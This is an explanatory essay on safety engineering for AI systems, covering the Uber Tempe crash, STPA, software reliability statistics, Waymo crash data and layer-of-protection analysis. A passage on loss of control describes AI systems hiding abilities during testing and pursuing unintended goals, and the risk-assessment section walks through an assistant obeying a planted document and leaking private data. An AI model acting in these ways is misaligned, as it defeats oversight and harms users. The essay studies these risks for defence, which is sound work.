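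The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, while travelling at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second). She was roughly 110 metres away, and a car braking hard on a dry road can stop from that speed in about 30 metres. But the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian and never predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software kept changing its label for her and was not programmed to react to jaywalkers. According to *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it reset its tracking with every new label, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's lane.

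Neither of these behaviours looks dangerous alone. A classifier should revise its label as an object comes closer, and a tracker can reasonably start afresh when it detects a new object. Together, they repeatedly erased the evidence that she was walking.

About 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. It then identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it would have required harder braking than the software's specifications allowed. The system was designed not to use emergency braking just to reduce the force of an impact, and it relied on the operator, who was looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

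The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as one of the contributing factors. It is hard to say which component an engineer should have repaired. Uber changed the design instead. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that its new software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

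Dobbe discusses a similar accident in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB concluded that the car's control system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path and could not do so.

### Why a trained model has no full specification

The premise that harm comes from failure would still hold if the wrong labels in Tempe counted as failures. Engineers can check whether a valve or the lander's software has failed by comparing its behaviour with the written requirement. If the requirement is wrong, they can write a better one. For example, NASA could have added a requirement that the computer discard any touchdown signal received while the legs were unfolding.

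Nobody can write the equivalent line for a pedestrian detector. Developers train the detector on examples because they can't define a pedestrian in pixels. Those examples serve as the specification, but they leave open what the detector should do with a scene unlike any of them.

Developers can still set a statistical target, such as detecting 99.9 per cent of the pedestrians in a test set. This target allows one miss in a thousand and does not specify which one. A detector that misses a pedestrian on the road may therefore still meet its specification.

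An analyst can write "misses a pedestrian" in an FMEA, as users of the adapted versions do. The row is useful, but it describes only one component's output. It doesn't show that a change in an object's label is harmless when the object is a parked van but fatal when it is a person walking into the lane.

The car industry covers harm of this kind in ISO 21448, published in 2022, which is separate from ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It applies when the equipment works but the function is not good enough for the situation, for example when low sun blinds a working camera. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying on a driving aid to drive the car by itself.

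Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Confirm by testing | Little to do |
| **Hazardous** | Improve the design or restrict its use | Search for them, and argue that few remain |

Engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios by driving on real roads, running simulations and varying conditions at random. Finding a scenario lets them address it, but does not by itself make the car safer. No search can show that every hazardous scenario has been found, so the manufacturer has to argue that the risk from those still unknown is acceptably low.

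The hazards in the Tempe crash were mostly known. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the anticipated risk of its system's functional limitations, including its inability to classify a pedestrian crossing the road midblock and predict her path. Uber therefore needed a better way to guard against known weaknesses more than a better way to find unknown ones.

### STPA on an AI that recommends a valve setting

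Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for this purpose, and she and John Thomas published a handbook for it in 2018. STPA defines an accident as a failure of control, meaning that the people and machines that should have kept a system within safe limits did not, whether or not any of them malfunctioned.

Suppose the reactor's owner installs a trained model that only advises. It reads the temperature and feed rate and shows the operator a recommended setting for the cooling valve.

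In step 1, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent, here death, injury and the destruction of the vessel. They then name the hazards, which include a mixture that is too hot and one that is too cold. Cold is a hazard because it slows the reaction, so unreacted liquid builds up and can all react at once when the vessel warms again. Reversing these hazards gives the constraint that the temperature must stay between two limits while the feed is running.

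**Step 2: control structure.** The analysts draw who or what controls what, and what information comes back. It is normally a diagram, but a table can hold a small one:

| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Information received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant manager | Sets the rules for using the advice | Operator | Shift reports |
| AI adviser | Recommends a valve setting | Operator | Temperature; feed rate |
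| Operator | Turns the valve | Cooling water | Temperature display; alarms; recommendation |

The last column already exposes a gap, since the adviser has no information about where the operator actually set the valve.

The analysts also have to decide how much authority the adviser has. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) addresses the same question for a system that warns doctors. The warning is information for doctors if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to use it, the system constrains their decisions and belongs above them in the diagram. Requiring the operator to justify every departure from the adviser's setting would likewise place the adviser above the operator, even with no change to its software.

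**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the analysts ask how it could lead to a hazard in four ways:

| Type | Example for the adviser |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | It does not recommend more cooling while the reaction is speeding up |
| Given when it causes a hazard | It recommends more cooling when the mixture is already too cold, and unreacted liquid builds up |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | It recommends opening the valve only after the reaction has outrun the available cooling |
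| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It withdraws the advice to cool at the first drop in temperature, before the reaction has slowed |

A thermometer, a valve and a screen could all be working correctly in every row. The analysts then repeat the exercise for the operator and the manager.

In step 4, the analysts identify causal scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might occur. Many of these explanations involve the controller's process model, its picture of the current state of the thing it controls and how that thing will respond. Dobbe cites Leveson's argument that accidents often occur when this picture does not match reality. The argument applies equally to human and machine controllers.

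The adviser could be the one that is wrong about the plant's state. Perhaps its training data came from months when operators always turned the valve at once. Today the operator is busy and has not turned the valve, but the adviser treats its last recommendation as carried out and does not recommend more cooling.

On another day, a blank screen could mislead the operator. The adviser gives no recommendation because the temperature has gone outside the range of its training data, but the operator takes the blank screen to mean "no change needed" and leaves the valve alone.

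The analysts turn each scenario into a requirement. The adviser must receive the valve's position, and the screen must distinguish "no change" from "no advice". A team that looked only at the model would probably have spent its money on making the model more accurate, which would not have met either requirement.

The same idea explains both accidents. The lander's computer treated the craft as landed when it was still 130 feet up. In Tempe, the software treated an object as having no history of movement, and the car's designers wrongly assumed that the operator would be watching the road.

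STPA is limited, though, because an analyst can ask an operator how she understands the plant, but cannot determine from a neural network's weights how it represents the plant. STPA can therefore identify the consequences of wrong advice and the information that would help the adviser, but not which temperature records will cause it to give wrong advice.

### Trials on AI systems

Most studies of STPA on AI examine whether people can use it, and few compare it with other methods. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer used a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, spending about five minutes introducing each method and ten discussing it. The order of the methods alternated between interviews.

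The participants thought both methods would bring structure to work that lacks it. They noticed that FMEA offers no systematic way to think about how people interact with a model, and they liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose. They also expected that drawing some social relationships as control and feedback arrows would distort them. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at", and thought companies might have to hire a new type of person to use them.

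These were first impressions from 30 people without expertise in safety engineering, only two of whom were engineers. The interviews are good evidence about the obstacles inside companies but cannot show whether either method finds hazards.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon then applied STPA to three real systems. The first was a Dutch project that used linear regression to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second was a Canadian project that used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, to adjust insulin doses automatically. The third was artists' use of image generators to draw storyboards. The lead author consulted developers and users, and drew three control diagrams for each system.

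The four steps needed few changes, such as adding privacy and creativity to the list of losses. In the sepsis project, the researchers noted that the data team could choose input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on those variables could score well in tests and still tell doctors only what they already suspect. In all three cases, the researchers found missing feedback between teams, such as between the people who build a data set and the people who later train a model on it.

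Although the analysis does not start from failure, the most common unsafe control actions were still malfunctions, such as an insulin pump that cannot release the required dose. An ordinary FMEA would list that malfunction too.

The researchers checked their results against the literature and with experts on each system, and four graduate students tried out a draft of the resulting guideline. The researchers did not apply another method to the same systems or compare the hazards they identified with later incidents. The trials show that trained analysts can complete an STPA of an AI system, but they do not show how much the analysis adds.

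*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a much larger worry, that people might lose the ability to direct or shut down advanced AI systems. It studies one simple arrangement, in which a human controls a process that contains an AI, and lists what could go wrong at each point in the control loop.

Many of the entries are flaws in the human's process model. Developers may believe they have trained a system to pursue one goal when the training rewarded a slightly different one, and their tests may not distinguish the two. They may also underestimate what the system can do because it hid its abilities during testing. Other entries concern the decision to act. A company may see that it should switch a system off but refuse because it depends on the revenue, or regulators may relax a rule because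 no accident has happened yet. The human may also act too slowly, which makes it especially hard to prevent actions with the wrong timing or duration.

This catalogue covers both commercial pressure and deceptive software, so an engineer can consider each in turn. Barrett and colleagues tested it on only one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency's AI agent that looks for bomb threats in chat messages, and found it straightforward to apply. They leave out both groups of interacting agents and AI that assists a human controller, so their table would not directly cover the adviser on the reactor. They do not claim that it is complete or better than other methods, and they leave open whether it can be used for systems far more capable than today's.

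### Probabilities, judgement and labour

STPA produces no probabilities. A plant owner might be able to afford a valve-position sensor or a new screen, but not both. STPA can show that each would remove a path to an accident, but not which path is more likely. The owner of a conventional plant would expect a LOPA to help with that decision.

Dobbe replies, following Leveson, that a probability can be a poor way to understand risk because it combines many different dangerous situations into one figure without describing any of them. A designer should assume that the model will sometimes be wrong, state what must never happen, and focus on whether the safeguards will prevent it. This reply is convincing for hazards that a designer can remove cheaply, as with the blank screen, but it does not help the owner choose between two expensive precautions. The owner could use the STPA scenarios as branches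 of a fault tree and estimate frequencies for the few that matter to the decision.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Rismani and colleagues accept that analysts' values and assumptions affect which losses they include and where they draw the system's boundary, and they call for industry standards for a good analysis. HAZOP has the same weakness, but STPA gives a reviewer somewhat more to check. A reviewer can see from a control table that a row lacks feedback, or that the analysts haven't considered one of the four types of unsafe action. It is harder to notice a controller that the analysts never drew, such as the supplier who updates the adviser's software overnight.

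The number of questions grows quickly. Three control actions and four types make 12 questions for the reactor. If the analysts consider each question under five conditions, such as start-up, cleaning and a faulty sensor, they have 60, and each may involve several causes. A real plant has far more than three control actions.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner propose using a language model for much of this work. They used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. With its help, they identified 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50 under human supervision. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

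Some of the results were useful. The researchers say they would not otherwise have considered that the app might send hikers to ecologically sensitive areas or onto trails in hazardous conditions. When they examined their plan for a monitoring dashboard, they realised that nothing ensured anyone would check it regularly.

Other entries are weaker. One of the 50 hazards is that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which describes a missing remedy rather than a dangerous state. The team designed controls for only three of the 50 and did not compare the list with one from experienced analysts. Listing possible hazards now takes very little effort, but someone who understands the system still has to do the more laborious work of deciding which ones are real, as was always the case.

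## Estimating how often an AI system will fail

The reactor's owner, who can afford either a valve-position sensor or a new screen, needs to know how often each kind of mistake would occur. For pumps, engineers estimate this by counting failures. If a hundred pumps of one model run for a year and eight of them stop, the rate is 0.08 per pump per year. With random failures like these, nobody can predict which pump will stop next, but the total stays fairly steady from year to year because wear, heat and dirt act on each pump separately.

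A systematic failure comes from a mistake that is in the product from the start. Khlaaf quotes the car industry's standard ISO 26262, under which such a failure has a "certain cause that can only be eliminated by a change of the design" or of something similar, such as the documentation. Every copy of the product contains the same mistake, so replacing one copy with another does not remove it. Running a hundred copies of a program on the same input therefore counts as only one trial.

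Most of a trained model's errors are systematic in this sense, because the same weights give the same answer for the same image. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so their answers vary, but training fixes how likely each answer is.

Khlaaf concludes that measuring the safety of software through random failures is "technically infeasible", and that the problem is worse for trained models. On this view, nobody can produce a numerical failure estimate for the AI adviser like the owner's figure of 0.08 for the pump.

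### A fixed fault and a random trigger

Software reliability researchers reject the first half of that conclusion. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the distinction between random and systematic failures "very misleading". The word "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure once the triggering input arrives, but not when that input will arrive. Users care about when the system will fail, which depends on when the input arrives.

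Suppose a guided vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space whenever low sun strikes wet paint at a certain angle. In a factory where the vehicle meets these conditions about twice a year, it fails about twice a year. In a factory without windows, the same vehicle still has the fault, but its failure rate is zero because sunlight never reaches the floor.

The vehicle therefore does have a failure rate, but only for a stated pattern of use. Littlewood makes the same point about operating systems, whose reliability can differ greatly from one site to another.

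Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, turned this idea into a simple model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with a small probability p. The chance that it fails at least once in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt). Engineers use the same formula for a part that fails at random at a rate of Kp per hour, so the formula applies to software even though the underlying fault is not random.

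The model assumes that inputs occur independently of whether they trigger the fault. This is reasonable for sunlight on a factory floor, but not for an attacker, who looks for inputs that make the system fail and reuses the ones that work. Once users begin to search for a system's weaknesses, its past failure rate is a poor guide to how often it will fail.

Khlaaf's other complaint, that a failure rate does not identify the cause, still holds. An engineer who knows only that the vehicle has two collisions a year cannot tell that wet paint is causing them, and so cannot repair the vehicle. But the owner still needs the rate to decide whether the vehicle may run before anybody has found the cause.

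### Three divided by the hours of testing

How long would a test have to last? Suppose a system runs for n hours without failing. If its true failure rate is r per hour, the probability of such a clean run is e^(−rn). A high rate makes a clean run unlikely, so the tester looks for the rate at which the probability falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, and r is about 3/n.

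If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a test of this length would finish without a failure less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound. The 99 per cent bound is about 4.6/n, so showing the same rate with greater confidence takes a longer test. A single failure during the test raises the 95 per cent bound to about 4.7/n.

Designers of civil aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Setting 3/n equal to one in a billion gives three billion hours:

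| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit | Time for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million per hour | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Butler and Finelli used a stricter target of one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each. They calculated that, at this rate, a test of a single unit would take about 1.1 million years on average to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years.

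Assessors can supplement testing with other knowledge about a system, using a Bayesian assessment to combine the two. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined how much this helps. If an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate and the system runs for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is n/(n + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. An assessor who is confident after that test that the system will run for a billion hours without failing must have been nearly as confident before it.

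### Why fixing faults does not shorten the wait

As developers repair the faults they find in a program, the time between failures grows. Reliability growth models extrapolate this trend in an attempt to predict a low failure rate before it has been observed.

Littlewood gives figures from the debugging of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds, less than a fourfold increase for nearly twelve times as much running time.

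Testing brings diminishing returns because testers find the most troublesome faults first. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in 5,000 years of use. A program with a thousand such faults would fail about every five years, and repairing one would reduce the failure rate by only a thousandth. Driving may be similar, with a great many strange scenes that are each very rare.

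Butler and Finelli extended the trend from a real experiment to the aviation target. To reach that target, the developers of one program would have had to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood's cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the hours since the last change. Under that rule, retraining a model resets the count to zero, which is a serious problem for systems that change often.

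### Where testing is enough

These figures rule out the most ambitious claims. More modest ones are within reach, particularly for a safeguard that has to act only occasionally.

The reactor's automatic trip needed to work 99 times in a hundred. If a trained model decided when to trip the feed, the same argument would apply, with demands in place of hours. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, put the number of demands without a failure needed to support that figure at 300 for 95 per cent confidence, or 460 for 99 per cent. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station needed its software-based protection system to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, which calls for 3,000 trials without a failure at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers carried out extensive statistical testing of the software after the station received its licence.

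The reactor loses its cooling only once in ten years, so 300 real demands would take 3,000 years, and the owner would have to simulate them. Butler and Finelli accept that an infrequently used system can be tested much faster than it runs in real use. In their example, a program receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it. Little more than a year of testing could establish a failure rate of around one in a billion ten-hour missions.

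A computer can run a neural network on thousands of images a minute, but to measure how often the network fails, someone must know the right answer for every image. Butler and Finelli warn that checking a program's answers often takes longer than producing them. For a pedestrian detector, people may have to label the images by hand.

The trials also have to be independent. The guided vehicle's camera takes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the vehicle misreads a wet patch for two seconds, it makes 20 errors with one cause. The tester should therefore count encounters with floors, people and pallets, which accumulate far more slowly than frames.

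Ladkin and Littlewood add two conditions that are harder to meet than the required number of trials. Testers must notice every failure, and the test inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in service. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. The maker's records don't include that combination because it never occurs in normal use. If it occurs now and then at a new customer's site, the software will fail there no matter how many failure-free hours the records contain.

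They also describe software whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Its earlier clean record came only from periods when GPS was available. A trained model can depend on a feature of its surroundings that nobody intended it to use, such as the colour of a factory's floor, and its developers are even less likely to know about the dependence.

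In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but doubts that they can do so in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who merely follows them may miss a chance to reduce risk where it was possible to measure reliability.

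### How aircraft earn a figure that nobody can test

If no test can show that software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours, then no test has shown this for aviation software either. Littlewood noticed this in the 1980s and, as Strigini (2025) recalls, asked how Airbus had turned a required failure probability into a "claimed fact" for fly-by-wire, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Strigini also notes that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe.

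Confidence in aircraft software comes largely from knowing its design. Engineers write down what the software must do, review the code against those requirements and test each part. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure of this checking. It attributes the accidents to wrong or missing requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. The method is slow and expensive, but it has a long record.

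Developers of a neural network cannot rely on that record, because they have no comparable account of how the network reaches its answers. Bloomfield and Rushby say that this forces them to test it from the outside, which gives "very low confidence". They distinguish how safe a system is from how sure anyone can be of its safety. A trained detector might fail only once in a billion hours, but its developers would have no good reason to believe it. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore surround it with other devices that engineers can understand, which helps only to the extent that those devices fail independently of the detector.

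### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Robotaxis are a rare example of an AI system whose failures in service accumulate in large numbers. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, publishes its mileage by city. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta without a person at the wheel.

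The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Implied human total | Implied Waymo total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,026 | about 185 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

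The last two columns are calculated from the other two. If 841 crashes are 82 per cent of the human total, that total is about 1,026, and subtracting 841 leaves 185.

With 185 injury crashes, chance moves the rate by only about 15 per cent either way. The rate based on three serious crashes is much less certain. A fleet whose true average was anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes could plausibly have had three, so the reduction might be as small as 85 per cent or as large as 99. This calculation assumes the human benchmark is exact, which it is not.

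A distance of 271 million miles is barely enough to compare a fleet's death rate with that of human drivers. A fleet that had driven that far without any deaths could claim, at 95 per cent confidence, only that its rate was below 1.1 per 100 million miles. That is hardly different from the average for American drivers, which is a little over one.

Aviation's target of one in a billion per hour is even further away. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million miles is about 13.6 million hours of driving. If a kind of accident never happened in that time, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on its rate of about one in 4.5 million hours. Supporting an upper bound of one in a billion hours would take 60 billion miles without such an accident. Waymo's total rose from more than 220 million miles at the end of March to 271 million three months later, and at that pace the fleet would need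 about 300 years to drive that far.

These are the company's own figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has checked an earlier part of the record. It compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes that must be reported to the police. In Austin, however, their rate was higher than human drivers'. The 68 per cent doesn't contradict the company's 82 per cent, since the two studies count different crashes over different years. But the Austin result shows that an average over several cities may be wrong for one of them.

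The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the figures also cannot be used to estimate a rate for unmapped country lanes. The fleet's software has changed over the years too, and Littlewood's rule, applied strictly, would count only the miles driven since the last update. That seems too severe for injury crashes, where the results have stayed similar from one report to the next, but it is a fair objection to any claim about very rare events.

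### The space shuttle's three different risks

The older industries also struggled to estimate risk when they had few failures to count. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the lower ones. He pointed out that if the chance were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

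A range safety officer found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 past rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. After allowing for better parts and more careful inspection, he estimated a failure rate of roughly 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success had to be very close to 1. Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be, which was much the same question Littlewood had asked Airbus.

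As the programme ended, NASA's analysts used 30 years of experience to estimate the risk throughout its history. They put it at about 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 for the last. For the earliest flights, the managers' estimate had therefore been too low by a factor of about 10,000, and even the engineers had been too optimistic.

There is also some reason to doubt the recalculated figure of 1 in 10. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If each of the 24 earlier flights had carried that risk, the chance of completing them all safely would have been 0.9^24, or about 8 per cent. NASA may have been lucky, or the later estimate may be too high, and the flight record alone is not enough to tell which.

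The engineers' figure was still close to the programme's final record of about one loss in every 68 flights. They could reason from thousands of launches of similar machines. No such record exists for much of what people fear from advanced AI.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment propose a way to estimate the risk of failure in general-purpose systems, such as large language models, without the usual inputs to a probabilistic risk assessment. They accept that these inputs are missing, because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and new releases and further training keep changing the system.

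The assessors first look for hazards, using a taxonomy with four main headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to (such as the internet or a company's files), and which parts of people's lives or society it could damage. They take one item at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for this system while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from both incompetence (failing at something useful) and competence (succeeding at something dangerous). Then they look at pairs of items, since knowledge of computer security is more dangerous in a system that can also reach other computers.

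Next they trace a pathway from each hazard to a harm. They can work forwards from the hazard, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant adds outside documents to its reference material, and an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The assistant stores the document, retrieves it later while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends private data to a stranger.

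The assessors then judge how likely and how severe each pathway is. They choose from broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, using tables that describe reference cases for each level. They record their evidence, assumptions and uncertainty at every step, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

Assessors base their numbers for the technical steps on tests, attacks by hired testers and the record of similar systems. For the steps that pass through society, Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to rely mostly on structured expert judgement, in which specialists estimate a quantity from historical parallels and other evidence and explain their reasons. Experts therefore supply many figures that would come from failure records in a PRA of a pump.

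The poisoned document shows what this does to the answer. The figures below are invented, and the multiplication is a simplified illustration of the approach:

| Step | Low | High | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers plant a document | 1 a year | 10 a year | Incident reports and judgement |
| The assistant stores and retrieves it | 0.1 | 1 | Tests |
| The assistant obeys it | 0.01 | 0.1 | Trial attacks |
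| Nothing blocks the outgoing message | 0.1 | 1 | Tests and judgement |
| **Private data leaks** | **0.0001 a year** | **1 a year** | Multiplication |

Each of the four bands spans a factor of ten, so the result can be anywhere from one leak in 10,000 years to one every year. The four true values are unlikely to all lie at the same end of their bands. If each is equally likely to be anywhere within its band on a logarithmic scale, and the errors are unrelated, there is a 90% chance that the leak rate is between about one in 900 years and one in 11. But if one overly optimistic team filled in all four rows, its errors would all be in the same direction, and the wider range would be the right one to report.

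More testing could narrow the estimates in some rows. If 50 out of 1,000 trial attacks succeeded, the third figure would be about 0.05, with a margin of less than 0.02 either way. But it would describe only the attacks the testers tried, and an attacker who learns how the assistant resists those will write a different document.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics say that such figures make guesses look like measurements. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observe that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give only "a very broad plausible range" when a regulator wants a clear threshold. The critics have in mind figures like the shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000, which people quoted for years although no evidence supported it.

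Wisakanto and colleagues answer that their bands avoid implying more precision than the evidence supports. They also prefer a mediocre answer to the right question over an excellent answer to the wrong one. The bands help, but a report card can undo this benefit if readers look only at the overall grade and not the range behind it.

Rating likelihood in words is no safer than using numbers, because an assessor who calls a leak "unlikely" may mean once in ten years or once in 10,000, and nobody can check which. Even Khlaaf, who rejects failure rates for software, uses likelihood bands. In one illustration, Khlaaf rates the chance that a language model produces harmfully biased text as "occasional", defined as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, but doesn't say whether that is per answer or per year. If 1 in 1,000 answers were biased, a service that gives 100 million answers a day would produce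 100,000 biased ones daily. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 per year, the service would almost never produce one.

Whether a broad range is useful depends on the decision. If the company could tolerate one leak a year, the estimate for the poisoned document is good enough, because even its worst case meets that limit. If the company could tolerate only one leak in 50 years, the limit falls inside the range, so the company can't tell from the estimate whether the system meets it. It could then get better evidence or add a safeguard. Raman and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of safety when setting limits, which here would mean acting as though the higher figures were true.

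The objection is strongest for catastrophes that have never happened, because every row of the table would rest on judgement and no later count could correct it. Experts can at least practise on events that recur. A company could ask its assessors to forecast how many trial attacks will succeed next quarter, or how many times staff will have to override the assistant, and compare the forecasts with the results. If assessors are regularly wrong by a factor of ten about such events, the company has good reason to distrust their estimates for a catastrophe that would end civilisation.

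## Whether safeguards fail independently

An owner who cannot show that a trained component fails rarely enough can put safeguards around it. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) takes one cause and one consequence at a time and estimates the remaining risk by multiplying the frequency of the cause by the probability that each safeguard fails.

The reactor loses its cooling once in ten years. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) gives 0.1 as a typical probability that an operator fails to respond to an alarm, and the automatic trip fails one time in 100. The expected frequency of overheating with the feed still running is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years. The operator makes the accident ten times rarer, but only if the operator's failures are independent of the trip's failures and of the loss of cooling.

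### What counts as a layer

Chemical engineers have strict rules about which safeguards they may include when multiplying failure probabilities. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, sets three conditions. A protection layer must be able to prevent the harm by itself, it must be independent of the initiating event and every other layer, and people must be able to check that it still works.

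A layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do and do it in time to prevent the harm. An alarm is therefore only part of a layer, which also includes the operator and the valve the operator closes.

If two layers share a sensor, a valve or a person, the analyst may count them only once. When a tank overflows because its gauge has stuck, an alarm that relies on the same gauge does not count. The simplest approach also assumes that a person whose mistake started the problem will not respond correctly to the alarm that follows. If the reactor's operator had caused the loss of cooling by closing the wrong valve, the estimate would go back to once in 1,000 years.

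The guidance lets analysts relax this rule if they can show "sufficient" independence through detailed analysis. Even then, they may claim credit for at most two functions of the plant's ordinary control system, and some companies allow only one. Analysts must also check whether operators have come to rely on an automatic aid, such as software that detects stuck gauges, to know when to act. An operator who waits for the reactor's AI adviser before touching the valve would be relying on an automatic aid in the same way.

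### The guided vehicle's four layers

Chambers fills in a LOPA sheet for the factory's guided vehicle. The initiating event is a navigation error that occurs because the factory has changed since the AI was trained. The figures are illustrative:

| Event or layer | Figure | Chambers's note on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation error | 0.1 per year | |
| Anomaly detector fails to stop the vehicle | 0.1 | May fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data |
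| Remote operator fails to override | 0.1 | Operator may be tired or respond late |
| Separate lidar system fails to avoid the collision | 0.01 | Different sensor and algorithm make shared failures less likely |
| Hard-wired emergency stop fails | 0.1 | Independent of the AI software, but an operator has to use it |
| **Collision** | **0.000001 per year** | |

The result is one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000 years. But the multiplication does not reflect the notes in the last column.

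The probability that two events both happen is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), where P(B given A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. An analyst may replace P(B given A) with P(B) only if A makes B no more or less likely.

If the anomaly detector was trained on the same pictures as the main AI, it might classify a newly polished floor as normal when the main AI mistakes that floor for open space. In the worst case, the detector misses every error the main AI makes, and its probability of missing an error rises from 0.1 to 1. The remote operator may be relying on the detector for a warning, and people who supervise automation often react too late anyway.

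| Assumption | Calculation | Collisions per year | Against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.000001 | Ten times better |
| Detector always misses the main AI's errors | 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.00001 | Only just met |
| Operator also fails to react | 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.0001 | Ten times too high |
| Nobody presses the emergency stop | 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 × 1 | 0.001 | 100 times too high |

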